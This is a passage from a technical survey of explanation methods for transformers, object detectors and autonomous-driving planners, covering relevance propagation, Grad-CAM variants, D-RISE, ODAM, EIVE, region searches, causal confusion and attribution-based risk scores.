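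The softmax also causes trouble because it outputs equal weights even when all similarities are zero, so relevance can flow along them although the input supplied no evidence. On two sets of film reviews, You et al. found that CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax, agreed better than AttnLRP with the effect of removing words one at a time, even though AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. CP-LRP's advantage came mostly from the middle and later layers.

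Arras and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on sentences where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, so a correct explanation should highlight the subject. In the Llama-3.2-1B language model, one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject in 88% of sentences with AttnLRP and 69% with CP-LRP. In GPT-2 small, CP-LRP did better, with 74% against 71% for AttnLRP, and they couldn't explain the reversal. These results come from text, and the better rule differed even between language models, so an engineer can't assume that either one suits a camera network without testing it there.

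They also made AttnLRP easier to run. Their program rewrites each product as half the product plus a frozen copy of the other half. This keeps the output the same but halves the gradient, so ordinary gradient times input yields the equal split. The program ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates LRP differently, by attaching the rules to the individual operations that the training software records, so each architecture doesn't need new code. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that combine images and text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a closely related scheme to forecasting models and ranks the input variables by their absolute scores, averaged over many samples.

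A transformer also needs each patch's position, which it gets from a positional encoding, such as a learned list of numbers added to each token. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP dropped the relevance that reaches these encodings. Their version adds it back to the patch's score. They tested it on three sizes of the image classifier DeiT by masking the least relevant pixels first, so that a good attribution keeps accuracy high for longer. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 43.8 to 50.1 for the smallest model and from 52.2 to 55.0 for the largest. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, their method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on the smallest model. Position may matter more in driving scenes, where the sky is nearly always at the top, than in their photographs of single objects, but they didn't test driving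 scenes.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that the original CAM formula works unchanged for transformers that average their patch tokens before the final linear layer, with patches in place of cells. Many vision transformers instead add a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches, and base the decision on it alone. Grad-CAM then has no obvious feature map to use.

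Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places inside each layer from which a program could take a feature map, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the layer's output. The program can then average the gradients over the patches or take them from the class token. These choices give 12 possible heatmaps per layer, and the raw attention weights add a thirteenth, so a standard model with 12 layers has 156 possible heatmaps for one image and one class. In their examples, some heatmaps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the others. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank because the decision uses only the class token there, so the gradient at the patches is zero.

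Few researchers report which version of Grad-CAM they used. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited a source for it. A researcher could generate heatmaps with many versions, pick the one that best matches the pedestrian, and still correctly call it Grad-CAM. Tests that randomise the network's weights can expose some bad versions, but readers can't use them to identify which version produced a published heatmap.

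### How CAM relates to Shapley values

Cai connects the two families by treating each position in the feature maps as a player and the class score as the proceeds. Exact Shapley values would require the score for every set of positions, so Cai replaces the score with its linear approximation at the actual input. Each position then contributes the same amount whichever others are present, and its Shapley value is its gradient times its activation, summed over the maps. HiResCAM computes this same value and then applies a ReLU. Grad-CAM does the same, but first averages the gradients over each map.

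If the layer comes just before global average pooling and a linear classifier, the class score is an exactly linear function of the cells. In the earlier example, the values 2, −1, 1 and 0 are therefore the exact Shapley values of the four cells. The ReLU then removes the −1, so the published heatmap loses the property that the theory guarantees.

At any earlier layer, the link to Shapley values is only as accurate as the linear approximation. For the neuron, the approximation gives (2, 1), while the true Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2). Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, adds a term for the curvature of the class score, and in tests on 12 image networks it usually gave more accurate explanations than gradients alone. The added term doesn't correct the error for this neuron, which has a kink at the threshold but no curvature at the input.

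According to Eshghi and colleagues, LIFT-CAM treats whole feature maps, rather than positions, as the players in the Shapley calculation. It estimates their Shapley values by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, then uses those estimates as the weights in the CAM sum. A "Shapley-based" heatmap may therefore divide credit among positions in the image or among patterns the network has learned, but in neither case among pixels.

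## Camera images: explaining a single detected object

An attribution explains one output number. A classifier outputs one number per class for the whole image, but a detector proposes hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a probability for every class and, in some detectors, an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. The software then drops boxes with low confidence, and where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one (non-maximum suppression). To explain why the detector found a pedestrian at the kerb, an engineer has to choose which of these numbers to explain. If the attribution method alters the image, the engineer also has to find the same pedestrian among the new boxes.

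A detected object's position needs explaining as well as its class. A box that ends at a pedestrian's knees can have the right class and still mislead the planner about where the person is standing. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors but mainly explain the class and can't deal with the position.

Grad-CAM also mixes up objects of the same class. Suppose a feature map responds to people and has the value 4 in a left cell and a right cell, with one pedestrian in each. The score of the left detection depends only on the left cell, so its gradient is, say, 0.2 in the left cell and 0 in the right. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.1 and multiplies the whole map by the average, giving 0.4 in both cells. The heatmap for the left pedestrian therefore highlights the right one just as strongly.

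Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, measured this on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They found that 73% of the Grad-CAM heat that fell on objects was on objects other than the one being explained.

### D-RISE: masking the image and finding the object again

D-RISE, a black-box method, extends the random masking of RISE to detectors in five steps:

1. Describe the target by its box, an objectness of 1, and class probabilities of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest.
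2. Draw about 5,000 random masks as in RISE, each from a 16 × 16 grid whose cells are visible with probability 0.5, and shift each mask by a random amount.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and collect all the boxes it proposes.
4. Compute the similarity of each proposed box to the target, and give the mask the highest similarity as its weight.
5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add them up.

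A pixel scores high if the detector could still find the object when that pixel was visible. The similarity of target t and proposal j is

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, and Oⱼ is the proposal's objectness.

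Suppose a target box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. In one masked image, the nearest proposal is the same size but lies 10 pixels to the right, so the IoU is 3,000/5,000 = 0.6. Its probabilities are 0.4 for pedestrian and 0.3 for cyclist, which gives a cosine of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and its objectness is 0.5. The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A second pedestrian nearby has a perfect class match and an objectness of 0.95, but an IoU of only 0.1, so the similarity is 0.095. The mask's weight is the larger of the two similarities, 0.24. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal needs a high value for all three to score well.

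According to *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds per image with the one-stage detector YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in a single step. They took 170 seconds with the two-stage Faster R-CNN, which first looks for promising regions and then classifies them. The same runs can be used to explain every object in the image, so explaining thirty pedestrians takes about as long as explaining one.

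A 16 × 16 grid is coarse for driving images. On a frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, each cell measures 128 × 64 pixels, larger than many distant pedestrians. A finer grid needs more masks to keep the heatmap from filling with speckles.

D-RISE can also fail when a detector has few classes. Zhao and Chan tested it on CrowdHuman, a set of crowded scenes in which the only class is "person". The point D-RISE scored highest lay inside the right box for just 1.5% of people, compared with 83% of objects on COCO. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the class probabilities, which carry little information when there are few classes. With a single class they carry none, because the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. D-RISE would have the same problem with a detector built only for pedestrians, and its formula would need some other measure of confidence.

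### ODAM: the gradient of one detection

ODAM (object detector activation maps) uses gradients, like Grad-CAM, but doesn't average them over the whole feature map. For a number Y that belongs to one detection, and feature maps Aₖ, the heatmap is

H = max(0, Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ)

where ∘ multiplies cell by cell and Φ blurs the gradients slightly, by an amount that depends on the size of the object. Without the blur, the two pedestrians above would score 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 4 × 0 = 0. The blur is there because raw gradients are noisy, and it can let a little heat leak onto a close neighbour.

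Y can be any output of the detection that has a gradient. Zhao and Chan saw heat mostly near the centre of the object when they used the class score, and across the object's extent when they used the box coordinates. In FCOS, the one-stage detector they used for these examples, larger coordinate values mean a larger box. A coordinate heatmap therefore shows what pushed that side of the box outwards, and the final max(0, ·) removes whatever pulled it inwards. They also combined the five maps into one by taking the highest value at each pixel, but this loses the separation between class and position that makes the method useful.

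On COCO, ODAM and D-RISE were almost equal on deletion, with areas under the curve of 72.7 and 73.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better. ODAM did better on insertion, with 50.3 against 43.4. Of the ODAM heat that fell on objects, only 20% fell on objects other than the one being explained. ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per heatmap, while D-RISE took about 3 minutes per image.

Zhao and Chan then tried to reduce the leakage by training the detector differently. They added one penalty for when two detections of the same object had different heatmaps, and another for when detections of different objects had similar ones. This made the maps tidier but slightly less faithful, as insertion fell to 46.7 and deletion rose to 74.5. They suggest that a map confined to one object leaves out context that the detector uses. An engineer can't use this training to explain a detector already on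 the road, because it produces a different detector.

The tidier maps can also help detect people in crowds, where non-maximum suppression may delete a real person's box because it overlaps a neighbour's. Zhao and Chan kept both boxes if the heatmaps showed that they came from different people, which raised FCOS's recall on CrowdHuman from 93.2% to 95.5%. Processing time rose from 0.11 to 0.18 seconds per image, which is a lot for a moving car.

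### EIVE: reading the attention of a transformer detector

DETR (detection transformer) and its successors start with a fixed number of object queries, which are learned lists of numbers. In each layer of the decoder, every query gathers information from the image through cross-attention, a weighted average over image positions. At the end, each query outputs one box or "no object". Since each query corresponds to at most one object, its attention weights look like a ready-made heatmap for that object.

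*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) explains a detection using the decoder's attention weights, without gradients or masks. Given a target class and box, the method multiplies each query's probability for that class by the IoU of its box with the target box, and picks the query with the highest product in the last layer. It then follows that query back through all six decoder layers and maps its attention weights in each one. A layer counts for more if the query's class and box already matched the target there.

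To combine the layers, the program calculates the weighted arithmetic mean and the weighted geometric mean at each position, multiplies the two and takes the square root. The geometric mean lowers the result where the layers disagree. With two equally weighted layers, a position with values 0.4 and 0.4 gets 0.4. A position with 0.79 and 0.01 has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is 0.09, so it gets only 0.19. As a result, attention that appears in only one layer, often on the background, fades from the map.

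They tested the method on 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, using only objects the detector had found correctly. The table gives the results for Deformable-DETR, a version of DETR in which each query reads from a few points at several scales. VPS is a search over image regions. The overlap column gives the results of the insertion test with the box's IoU in place of the class confidence.

| Method | Insertion, class | Deletion, class | Insertion, overlap | Pointing game | Seconds per object |
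|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 2% | 0.53 |
| ODAM | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.332 | 65% | 0.54 |
| D-RISE | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.273 | 46% | 16.0 |
| VPS | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.093 | 10% | 238 |
| EIVE | 0.235 | 0.156 | 0.559 | 99.8% | 0.37 |

EIVE is clearly ahead on insertion and on pointing at the object, but D-RISE and ODAM are slightly better on deletion. Xiang and colleagues explain a similar result on another dataset by saying that methods based on altering the image mark wider areas, so deletion removes more of the evidence at once. If so, EIVE's compact maps may leave out some of what the detector relied on. D-RISE used only 2,000 masks here rather than its usual 5,000. No method did well with the original DETR, where the best insertion score was 0.011 and the best deletion score was 0.84, so the ranking there means little.

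The method itself also gives reason for doubt. An attention weight measures how much a query draws from a position, but not what information it draws or whether that information raised the score. The encoder has also mixed information from the rest of the image into each position before the decoder uses it, so a bright spot on a pedestrian's coat may partly reflect the zebra crossing. Xiang and colleagues themselves cite research showing that attention alone often fails to reflect the true basis of a decision. The insertion scores are decent evidence that their maps highlight something the detector needs, but with one map per object, the method can't separate the evidence for the object's class from the evidence for its position.

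ODAM works on DETR-type models, but less well than on the detectors its inventors mainly tested. On COCO, 73% of its heat fell inside the right box with FCOS, but only 26% to 35% with the five transformer detectors that Xiang and colleagues tried. This is probably partly because the heatmaps come from different layers. FCOS has fine feature maps just before its output, but DETR doesn't, so both teams used the last stage of the backbone, the network that first processes the image. That layer is coarse, and the gradient has to pass back through the decoder and encoder to reach it, which may also be why ODAM took 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object on DETR-type models instead of 2 milliseconds.

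Still, ODAM beat EIVE on class deletion with two of the five models. With DINO, the most accurate of the five, ODAM's highest-scored point was inside the object 82% of the time, compared with 73% for EIVE.

### SHAP and LIME over image regions

D-RISE's similarity score turns a detector into a function with a single output, which any other black-box method can also explain. For example, LIME can fit its linear surrogate to the similarity instead of a class probability, and KernelSHAP can divide the similarity among superpixels.

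*Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) uses KernelSHAP to explain a single detected object. The program divides the area around the target box into superpixels, hides some of them, finds the box in the altered image that best matches the target, and scores the match. It repeats this for many combinations and turns the results into a SHAP map. Superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so a wheel or a windscreen can get its own score, whereas a D-RISE grid cell may contain half a wheel and some road. Using superpixels only near the box reduces the number of model runs, but cues farther away get no score.

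*BSED* (2023) also uses Shapley values to divide up a detection score, and estimates them by sampling sets of each size. Its baseline is a black image, so the detector may react to the black patches themselves.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* adapts another masking method, MFPP, to detectors under the name D-MFPP. D-MFPP masks irregular segments of the image instead of grid cells, so it combines D-RISE's averaging with regions like LIME's.

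### Searching for the regions that matter

A search builds the explanation one region at a time. The program divides the image into, say, 50 regions, and looks for the region that matters most, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. For a set S of regions, it uses the score

G(S) = f(only S visible) + 1 − f(S hidden)

which is high if S is enough for the detection and the detection fails without it. A greedy search tries every remaining region at every step. With 50 regions this means 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 sets, and each takes two model runs, one with only S visible and one with S hidden. That makes 2,550 runs for one object, and 100 regions take 10,100.

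*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. It observes that most regions are clearly unimportant and don't need a new score at every step. The search runs in phases, and each phase begins by scoring all remaining regions once and accepting the best. The program shortlists regions whose gain is close to the best, drops very weak ones, and leaves the rest for the next phase. It then takes about 16 of the top regions from the shortlist, rescores only the most promising of them, and accepts or postpones them. When the gains become too small, a new phase begins.

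They tested it on COCO with Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that finds objects from a text description:

| Method | Model runs per object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 (shared by all objects) | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| ODAM | No count given | 0.310 | 0.052 |

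With 50 regions, PhaseWin keeps 92% of the greedy search's insertion score with about a fifth of the runs. The reduction depends on the detector. With another model, Florence-2, PhaseWin needed 2,184 runs, compared with 2,548 for the greedy search.

Its lead over D-RISE on insertion is less impressive than it looks, because the search picks regions by showing and hiding them, and the test also works by showing and hiding regions. Gu and colleagues themselves say that searches suit this test well. D-RISE did slightly better on deletion.

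Street scenes are harder for this approach. VPS, the slow method in the Cityscapes comparison, is the greedy search that PhaseWin speeds up. Its highest-scored point fell inside the object only 10% of the time, probably because its 50 regions are too large. Each covers about 42,000 pixels of a Cityscapes image, roughly a 205-by-205 square, so a distant pedestrian shares a region with a lot of pavement. PhaseWin would have the same problem with the same regions, and Gu and colleagues didn't test it on driving images. The obvious remedy is to use smaller regions near the target, but that would either take more runs or miss distant cues.

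### What the maps reveal about a detector's mistakes

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* describes false detections of street objects with a known cause, which the researchers planted. They put a coloured dot on a top corner of the box around each fire hydrant or stop sign in COCO photographs, then trained YOLOv3 on the result. On normal photographs, average precision fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, but did not fall for other classes.

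When they then moved the dot well away from any hydrant, it could make the detector find a hydrant in empty background, and the D-RISE map for that false detection highlighted the dot. When they moved the dot inside a real hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, so the detector was also using the dot to locate the hydrant's edges, which a class-only explanation would have missed.

An engineer could have found this fault before it caused any false alarms. The researchers cropped the heatmaps of all detected hydrants, scaled them to the same size and averaged them. The average had a bright spot in the top left corner, where hydrants have no notable features. Averaging the heatmaps of people from a normally trained detector showed that it relies more on their upper bodies than on their legs. This seems worth following up for cars, for instance by testing whether the detector still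 finds a pedestrian whose head and shoulders are hidden behind a van's mirror.

A planted dot is an easy target, since everyone knows where to look. Hogan ran a similar experiment with a marker above cars and added a useful control, a second detector trained on the same images without the marker. If the SHAP map of the control model also highlights the marker, the method is reacting to a conspicuous patch of the image rather than to what the detector learned. (For D-RISE, the researchers instead scrambled the detector's weights and confirmed that the maps turned to nonsense.)

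Natural errors need more interpretation, and the most useful technique is to compare two saliency maps of the same object. If a detector confuses one class with another, D-RISE can produce a map for each class, and the difference between them shows where the confusion arose. In one photograph, the detector mistook a television for a microwave because of its surroundings. In another, an umbrella's handle stretched the bounding box. The same comparison would apply to a cyclist whose bounding box includes a nearby signpost.

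Missed objects are the most dangerous errors, and gradient methods have trouble explaining them because they need a detection to start from. D-RISE can explain any box a person draws. For a backpack that the detector had missed, the map still highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector recognised the relevant features but lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. An empty map would suggest that the detector had never learned those features, and the fix would then be more training data rather than a different threshold. Software that rescales every heatmap to full brightness hides this difference, so the engineer also needs to see the raw similarities.

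Gu and colleagues compared explanation methods on objects that Grounding DINO had missed in COCO. Insertion scores were 0.216 for PhaseWin with 100 regions, 0.154 for D-RISE and 0.075 for ODAM. PhaseWin needed 2,160 runs per object and scored slightly higher than the full greedy search, which needed 10,100.

### Choosing a method

For teams with access to the network, ODAM is the natural first choice for everyday debugging of convolutional detectors. At 2 milliseconds per heatmap, it takes 40 seconds to explain 1,000 frames with 20 objects each, whereas D-RISE would need about 19 hours even with the fast YOLOv3. For DETR-type detectors, EIVE is faster and usually highlights the object more reliably, but ODAM is a sensible second check because it tracks the effect on the output and not just the attention. It seems wise to check a small sample with D-RISE before relying on either method.

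A detector can also be designed to produce its own explanation. *PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classifies each position by its similarity to a learned prototype of each class, and displays those similarities as a heatmap. Because the same similarities determine the class, no separate explanation method is needed. But there is one heatmap per class, so the original problem returns and the heatmap for cars highlights every car in the street.

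An auditor with a sealed detector has to choose between D-RISE and a search such as PhaseWin. D-RISE's 5,000 runs cover all the objects in an image, while PhaseWin's 537 cover one, so D-RISE takes fewer runs in total once an image has about ten objects, as an ordinary street scene does. D-RISE's masks are also independent, so the auditor can run them in parallel. PhaseWin is better for studying one failure closely, such as a missed pedestrian. If the supplier's interface returns only final boxes with a class and a confidence, D-RISE can still use the confidence in place of objectness, but it loses the information in the discarded boxes.

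ODAM's separate maps for the four box coordinates most directly explain why a box is in the wrong place. An auditor without access to the detector's internals could get something similar by running D-RISE with IoU as the only factor in the similarity score and comparing the result with the usual D-RISE map.

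## Camera images: explaining a planned path

A planner outputs a list of future positions, not a class with a confidence score. Hiding a pedestrian in the image may lengthen the path, bend it or leave it unchanged. To compute an attribution, an engineer therefore has to decide how to turn a change in the path into a single number.

The first driving networks that researchers explained with heatmaps avoided this problem because they output only a steering command. In 2017 and 2018, Bojarski and colleagues published heatmaps for NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steers from a front camera. Their method, VisualBackProp, averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, then multiplies these averages together from the last layer back to the first. The calculation doesn't use the steering angle, so the map shows where the network responded strongly but not whether that response affected the steering.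 Kim and Canny (2017) instead built attention into a steering network, then hid the highlighted areas to test which ones affected the steering, and kept only those. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, list both among the early work and point out that a saliency map shows where a model focuses but not what it has learned.

### Causal confusion

A network can imitate human drivers almost perfectly on recordings and still drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which works on the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a pedestrian alone doesn't make the network brake. An identical network trained with the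 dashboard masked learns to brake for the pedestrian and drives well. Causal confusion is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause.

The car's own past motion is a more common source of confusion, since drivers mostly keep doing what they did a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V, in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, with 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. Testing on more held-out recordings would not have exposed the fault, because past motion also predicts the driver's next action in those recordings.

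*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network on random subsets of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert about selected situations. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs, and the copycat paper objects that they demonstrated the method only in simplified environments. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), every other remedy addresses only one form of the problem, except repeatedly querying an expert, which is expensive.

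An attribution heatmap for braking could easily expose the dashboard fault by highlighting the light. But the car's speed isn't in the image, so a camera heatmap can look sensible even when the planner is mostly extrapolating the car's own motion. To detect this, the engineer also has to change the speed given to the planner.

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set the speed input to zero in VAD-tiny, a planner that uses cameras and the car's speed. On nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras, the average path error rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 4.02%. Some of this error is reasonable, since a planner that receives a speed of zero should plan for a stationary car.

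Tang and colleagues' own planner, CausalVAD, groups the training scenes into typical contexts and learns to subtract what those contexts alone would predict. Its error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. Both planners' errors grew about ninefold, although Tang and colleagues call CausalVAD much more robust. Its advantage is clearer with an unrealistic speed of 100 metres per second, which raised the error to 18.3 metres for VAD-tiny and 6.0 metres for CausalVAD.

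They also warn that relying on past motion works very well in open-loop tests, where software compares the planned path with the recorded one but the car never follows the plan. In closed-loop driving, the car does follow it, so a small deviation changes the next input and can grow.

### Attribution across six cameras

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, explain planners that take six camera images and output a path. They divide every image into superpixels and put the regions from all six cameras into one set *V*. For a subset *S* of regions, they compute two scores from the original path ŷ:

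F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ(S) is the path when only *S* is visible, ŷ(V∖S) is the path when *S* is hidden, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line (L2) distance between two paths. The sufficiency score F_suf is close to zero if *S* alone reproduces the path. The necessity score F_nec is large if hiding *S* changes the path. The total score F(S) is a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose a car is braking behind a van. For simplicity, this example compares only where the paths end. The original path ends 12 metres ahead. With only the van visible, it ends at 14 metres, and with only the van hidden, it ends at 27. The van's sufficiency is therefore −2 and its necessity is 15, for a total of 13 with equal weights. A patch of sky might give a 30-metre path on its own and leave the original path unchanged when hidden, for a total of −18. The region search for detectors in *PhaseWin*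 uses the same idea, with confidence in place of distance.

The distance doesn't show which way the planned path changed, so a region that makes the car brake can get the same score as one that makes it swerve. The heatmap therefore doesn't explain braking in particular. To explain braking, an engineer could replace the distance with the change in planned speed.

A greedy search over single regions is slow with six cameras, so Yang and colleagues search in two stages. They first merge neighbouring regions into groups and rank the groups. Then they rank the regions within each group, with all higher-ranked groups already selected. With 300 regions, the single-region search would score 45,150 subsets. With 30 groups of ten, the two-stage search scores 2,115, made up of 465 in the first stage and 55 per group in the second. Each region's attribution is the amount it added to F.

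Yang and colleagues tested the two-stage search on three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, and compared it with RISE and with a full greedy search called EAGLE. It took a fifth to a quarter as long as EAGLE and was slightly faster than RISE. On GenAD, it scored 0.778 on insertion and 0.109 on deletion, compared with 0.836 and 0.082 for EAGLE and 0.594 and 0.252 for RISE. They describe its faithfulness as much closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's. That's true of most of their results, but on UniAD its insertion score of 0.776 was closer to RISE's 0.735 than to EAGLE's 0.876.

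### Can the heatmap predict a bad plan?

Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to go wrong when it relies on a small part of what the cameras show. To test this, they take the absolute value of every pixel's attribution and divide by the total, so that the values *p* sum to 1 over all six images. They then compute three statistics:

- Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is zero if one pixel has all the attribution and highest if all pixels have the same amount.
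- Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each image, with more weight for cameras that have more attribution.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality between cameras. It is 0 if all six have equal attribution and 5/6 if one camera has all of it.

Low entropy, low variance and a high Gini coefficient indicate that the planner depends on little evidence. A regression combines the three into a risk score. The team compared this score with two measures of risk on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes: the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and whether the car would overlap the recorded position of any obstacle if it followed the plan.

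For collisions, they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one. Guessing gives 0.5. As a control, they repeated the regression with the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their distribution across cameras.

| Planner | AUROC, heatmap statistics | AUROC, object layout | AUROC, statistics of RISE heatmaps | Correlation of heatmap statistics with path error |
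|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.768 | 0.611 | 0.642 | 0.310 |
| UniAD | 0.770 | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.299 |
| GenAD | 0.765 | 0.635 | 0.728 | 0.307 |

The heatmap statistics reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for all three planners, while object layout reaches only 0.55 to 0.64. The heatmaps therefore contain information about risk that a count of the cars in view does not. Yang and colleagues say that the result held against ten further controls, including the car's own motion. When they fitted the regression on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. RISE heatmaps gave a weaker signal, 0.67 on average, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on their search method.

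A correlation of about 0.30 with path error is modest. An engineer who flags the 10% of plans with the highest risk scores would catch 40% to 42% of the worst tenth of plans, and the other flags would be false alarms. That is four times the rate expected by chance and would be useful for choosing which recordings to review. The scores aren't accurate enough to trigger braking, and they are far too slow to compute, since one heatmap takes 3 to 21 minutes.

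The best single statistic also depends on the planner. Entropy works best for BridgeAD and UniAD, but for GenAD its AUROC is only 0.61, compared with 0.72 for spatial variance. Anyone using a new planner would need to refit the regression on examples of that planner's failures.

All of this is open-loop, so the planner's choices never affect what it sees next, other road users never react to them, and a "collision" is an overlap with a box in a recording. Causal confusion could also go unnoticed, because dividing by the total attribution removes information about how much the cameras matter overall. A planner that hardly uses its cameras could have the same statistics as one that depends on them completely. It would be simple to also report how far the path moves when all six images are blank.

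### Removing one object at a time

Grey patches don't occur on real roads, so a planner may react to the patch as well as to the missing object. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead remove objects by inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background. If the van disappears, the road behind it appears in its place. (Other researchers delete road users from recorded tracks instead of images.)

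They chose 210 scenes from nuScenes and took the front-camera frame with the most objects from each. A detector found the objects, a segmentation model outlined them, and Google's Gemini painted them out one at a time. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and altered images. They ran these through Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines a vision-language model, which can reason about images in words, with a separate module that generates paths. The module samples several paths at random, so Panda and colleagues averaged them and measured how far the average path moved:

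AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(altered) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

where p̄ₜ is the average position at time step t of T. They also report the movement of the final position alone.

The clearest result concerns traffic lights. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average and its end point by 2.241 metres, compared with 0.229 and 0.672 metres for a green light. Removing a red light should have a larger effect, since the car then has less reason to stay put. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would tend to cause larger shifts at green lights, where the car is moving and its path is longer. However, the software could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

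The average movement was 0.663 metres for buses, 0.505 for trucks, 0.482 for traffic lights, 0.458 for people and 0.348 for cars. Larger objects tended to have a larger effect (rank correlation 0.22). Traffic lights are an exception, since they are small but rank above people and cars.

The results for individual objects are much less reliable. Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by their effect. Only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. On average, an object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart. With 14 or 15 objects per scene, that gap would be about seven places if the rankings were random. The rankings are therefore better than chance, but one run isn't enough for an engineer to blame a particular car.

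Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. That may be right, but random sampling of the paths could cause the same instability. One could test this by running the unaltered image twice with different seeds and measuring how far the path moves. Sampling noise would also explain their finding that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but it's also almost exactly what one would expect if most removals had no systematic effect on accuracy.

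Some of the rankings look absurd. A tennis racket ranked first in one scene, and in others a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the road. These could be real faults, but without repeated runs nobody can tell whether they happened by chance.

The inpainting also solves only part of the problem with unnatural inputs. Panda and colleagues gave the model a single still image from the front camera and set the images from all the other cameras to zero. This input is unusual even if the altered photograph looks realistic. The model might depend on the front view more than it normally would, and a pedestrian's direction of travel is harder to judge from one frame. Running the original and altered scenes with all cameras on would fix this, but the inpainting would then have to be consistent across views and over time.

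### Sharing the credit between objects

Removing one object at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing are each enough to make the car stop, the car still stops when either one is removed, so both score zero. Panda and colleagues mention scenes like this. Shapley values would split the credit between the light and the pedestrian.

PixelSHAP calculates Shapley values for whole objects. As Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, describes it, the program works in four steps:

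1. Find and outline the objects in the image.
2. Hide different combinations of them and put the same question to a vision-language model each time.
3. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure its cosine similarity to the original answer.
4. Use that similarity as the value v(S) in the Shapley formula, with the objects as players.

The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. If the answer is "yield to the pedestrian" and there are three pedestrians, each gets a separate score. A pixel heatmap may blur them together, particularly if they stand close.

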